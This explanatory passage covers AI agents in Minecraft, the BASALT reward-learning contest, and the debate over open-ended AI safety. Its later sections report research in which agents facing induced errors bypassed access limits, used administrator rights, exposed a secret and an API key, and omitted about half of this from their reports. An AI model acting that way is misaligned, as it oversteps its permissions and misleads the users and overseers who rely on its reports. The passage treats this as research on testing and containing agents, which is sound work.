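$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

If clip A has a reward one point higher than clip B, the model predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time. The team ran short of time and replaced human judges with simple rules that ranked a person's play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones.

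The reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy in all four tasks, but training on its reward did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left the reward model out of the final entry. A model could score well on these comparisons by recognising human play or a late stage of the game without learning what a good waterfall looks like, so high accuracy on comparisons is weak evidence that a reward model is suitable for training.

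In 2022 the organisers provided the Video PreTraining model, so entrants started with an agent that could already explore. They also collected 3,049 usable comparisons from 65 people. The table shows some average scores over the four tasks:

| Entrant | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Two expert human players | | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, first place | Trained image detectors and hand-written scripts | 0.73 |
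| UniTeam, second place | Copying a person's actions from the most similar recorded situation | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Behaviour cloning | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and a reward learned from people's comparisons | −0.36 |
| Random actions | | −1.35 |

GoUp built its houses with fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS, the previous year's winner, switched to learning from people's preferences and came ninth of eleven teams in the published ranking. Milani and colleagues acknowledge the tension between this ranking and the purpose of the contest, and they gave KAIROS a separate research prize for following that purpose closely.

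The BASALT competition showed that ordinary people can compare attempts at tasks for which nobody has written a reward, although they called 28% to 44% of the 2022 comparisons a draw. The results don't establish that learning from this feedback works better than scripts or imitation, but they are also weak evidence against it, because each team had at most four days of training on one modest graphics processor for all four tasks.

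It is also impossible to tell from the published scores how often agents harmed a village, because each judge gave only one overall preference. Even a separate count of harm would have been imprecise, because the 2022 contest used only ten test worlds. By the same calculation as before, an agent that left the village alone in all ten could still do damage in up to 26% of such worlds.

### The debate over open-ended systems

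These problems become harder when the system also invents its own tasks. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. An open-ended system is useful because it keeps producing surprises, but that also makes it hard to keep safe. Restrictions loose enough to preserve its creativity could also let through something harmful.

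In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues argue that AI can't go beyond human abilities without open-endedness. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. Its output is novel if it becomes harder to predict from what the observer already knows, and learnable if studying more of the past output improves the observer's predictions. They also expect open-ended models to become an important subject for safety research.

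Sheth, Wehner and colleagues replied in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that systems that keep changing by themselves are harder to align, predict and control, and that researchers have not studied these risks enough.

The two sides agree that open-ended systems are hard to predict, but they disagree about how much it matters whether people can keep up. Hughes's definition helps make this question more precise. If people are the observers, they can learn to understand what the system produces, though perhaps only after it has acted. If only another AI model can understand the output, people have to trust that model. SIMA 2's practice loop already relies on Gemini models to choose tasks and judge the attempts, although the results are still simple enough for a person to check on video.

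One reason to study such agents in games is that their mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. The SIMA Team calls its virtual worlds a "scalable and safe testbed". After the Gemini run, for example, the researchers had a record of every program and message. Faldor and colleagues argue that watching teams of agents in such a setting is one way to understand them before trusting them with real work. Games also allow controlled experiments, such as moving the coin, that would be difficult in a hospital or on a public road.

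The argument against this research is that it could also speed up the development of capable autonomous agents. Faldor's group points out that the teamwork and persistence used to beat the dragon are also useful in real work. These abilities would help an agent with a harmful goal just as much. The SIMA Team hopes its agent will eventually control robots, but it describes its precautions only briefly. It mainly gives a small group of academics and game developers early access so that it can gather their feedback.

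The strength of each argument depends on transfer. If little carries over from games, training agents in them adds little to dangerous capabilities, but behaviour in games is also a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. If a lot carries over, both the benefit and the risk are larger. Some research can also provide the benefit without the same risk. The Gemini run used an existing coding agent, so researchers learned from watching it without training a more capable model. SIMA 2's self-practice does create a more capable agent, at least in games, so the objection applies more strongly to it.

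### What agents do when something breaks

The Gemini agents won in Minecraft because they kept trying other approaches when their programs failed. On a real computer, the same persistence may lead an agent to use a file the user never mentioned or change a security setting without being asked.

Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Meltdowns* with simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data from a web page. They built a software container that produces chosen failures, such as a missing file, a web page error or denied access. Nobody gave the agent malicious instructions or tried to trick it.

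In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (65%), the agent took at least one action that the researchers rated medium or high in severity. Agents searched unrelated files, got around access limits, used administrator rights and tried to contact strangers. They left about half of this behaviour out of their final reports to the user. Using the same method on 406 successful runs without an error, the researchers found only one medium-severity action and no high-severity ones. The errors, rather than the tasks, therefore seem to have triggered the behaviour.

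In one run, the agent lacked permission to read a file containing a secret value. It searched the computer, found a log of administrator commands and discovered that it could use administrator rights itself. It then printed all the system's settings, which included the value and the researchers' own OpenAI key, and gave the user the value without opening the file. The researchers describe this as a permission error that turned into specification gaming, because the agent delivered what the user had literally asked for.

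All of these runs included a deliberate error, so the 65% does not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The figure also depends on the mix of errors. With GPT-5, a web page that lacked some of the requested details led to only four medium- or high-severity actions in 72 runs. When the whole page was missing, one agent program, Codex, made false or unsupported claims 80 times in 120 runs. The severity ratings are also broad. "Medium" includes drafting an email to a stranger without sending it, even though the email tool was simulated. A language model assigned the ratings, although experts agreed with its severity labels 89% of the time.

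Even with these limits, the comparison with error-free runs is good evidence that agents take risky actions nobody requested when something blocks their task. Better models alone may not solve this. Five of the 13 types of behaviour became more common with each more capable OpenAI model, though the researchers had fewer runs for most of these models. Raising the reasoning effort did not reduce the problem. In a small test with Claude Opus 4.8, telling the agent to persist until it reached its goal, which is close to what a long Minecraft run requires, raised the number of such actions from 39 to 52 in the same number of runs.

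Runs with unsafe behaviour tended to be longer, so stopping an agent that takes far more steps than usual might prevent some of it. But a first analysis by Jha and colleagues found that this would also stop a lot of useful work. The Gemini agents spent nearly 14 hours on the dragon, so they would probably have failed under such a rule.

### What a game sandbox can reveal

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what a program can affect. In the Gemini run, the programs inside Minecraft could control only the agents' own characters and could not write files or start other software. The agents ran on cloud machines where they could edit files, run commands and search the web, so containment depended on those machines as well as on the game. Agents under test can reach real systems outside their test environments, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described cases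 from 2026 in an August report.

Researchers can use a game to test whether an agent respects a limit when breaking it would help. For example, they could tell an agent not to take anything from a village, then make the materials it needs hard to find elsewhere. They could run the same task with plentiful materials as a control, as Jha's group did with its error-free runs. Because a game can record every block and item, a program could count the thefts without relying on the agent's report.

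A low rate of theft in Minecraft would not show that an agent would respect password protection elsewhere. Taking things from villages is a normal part of the game, and Minecraft training data probably includes many examples of it. The agent may have learned about permissions and private data from different material. A high rate would be just as hard to interpret, since the agent could treat a game as a place where such rules don't matter much.

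Researchers could measure how far the game results carry over by running the same models in both settings, with matching obstacles and equally clear limits. If the models that robbed villages also bypassed file permissions, developers could use a cheap Minecraft test to spot the risk before giving an agent access to a real computer. If the models' rankings in the two settings were unrelated, as they were across the four safety tests that Li's group compared, developers would have to test each kind of access separately.
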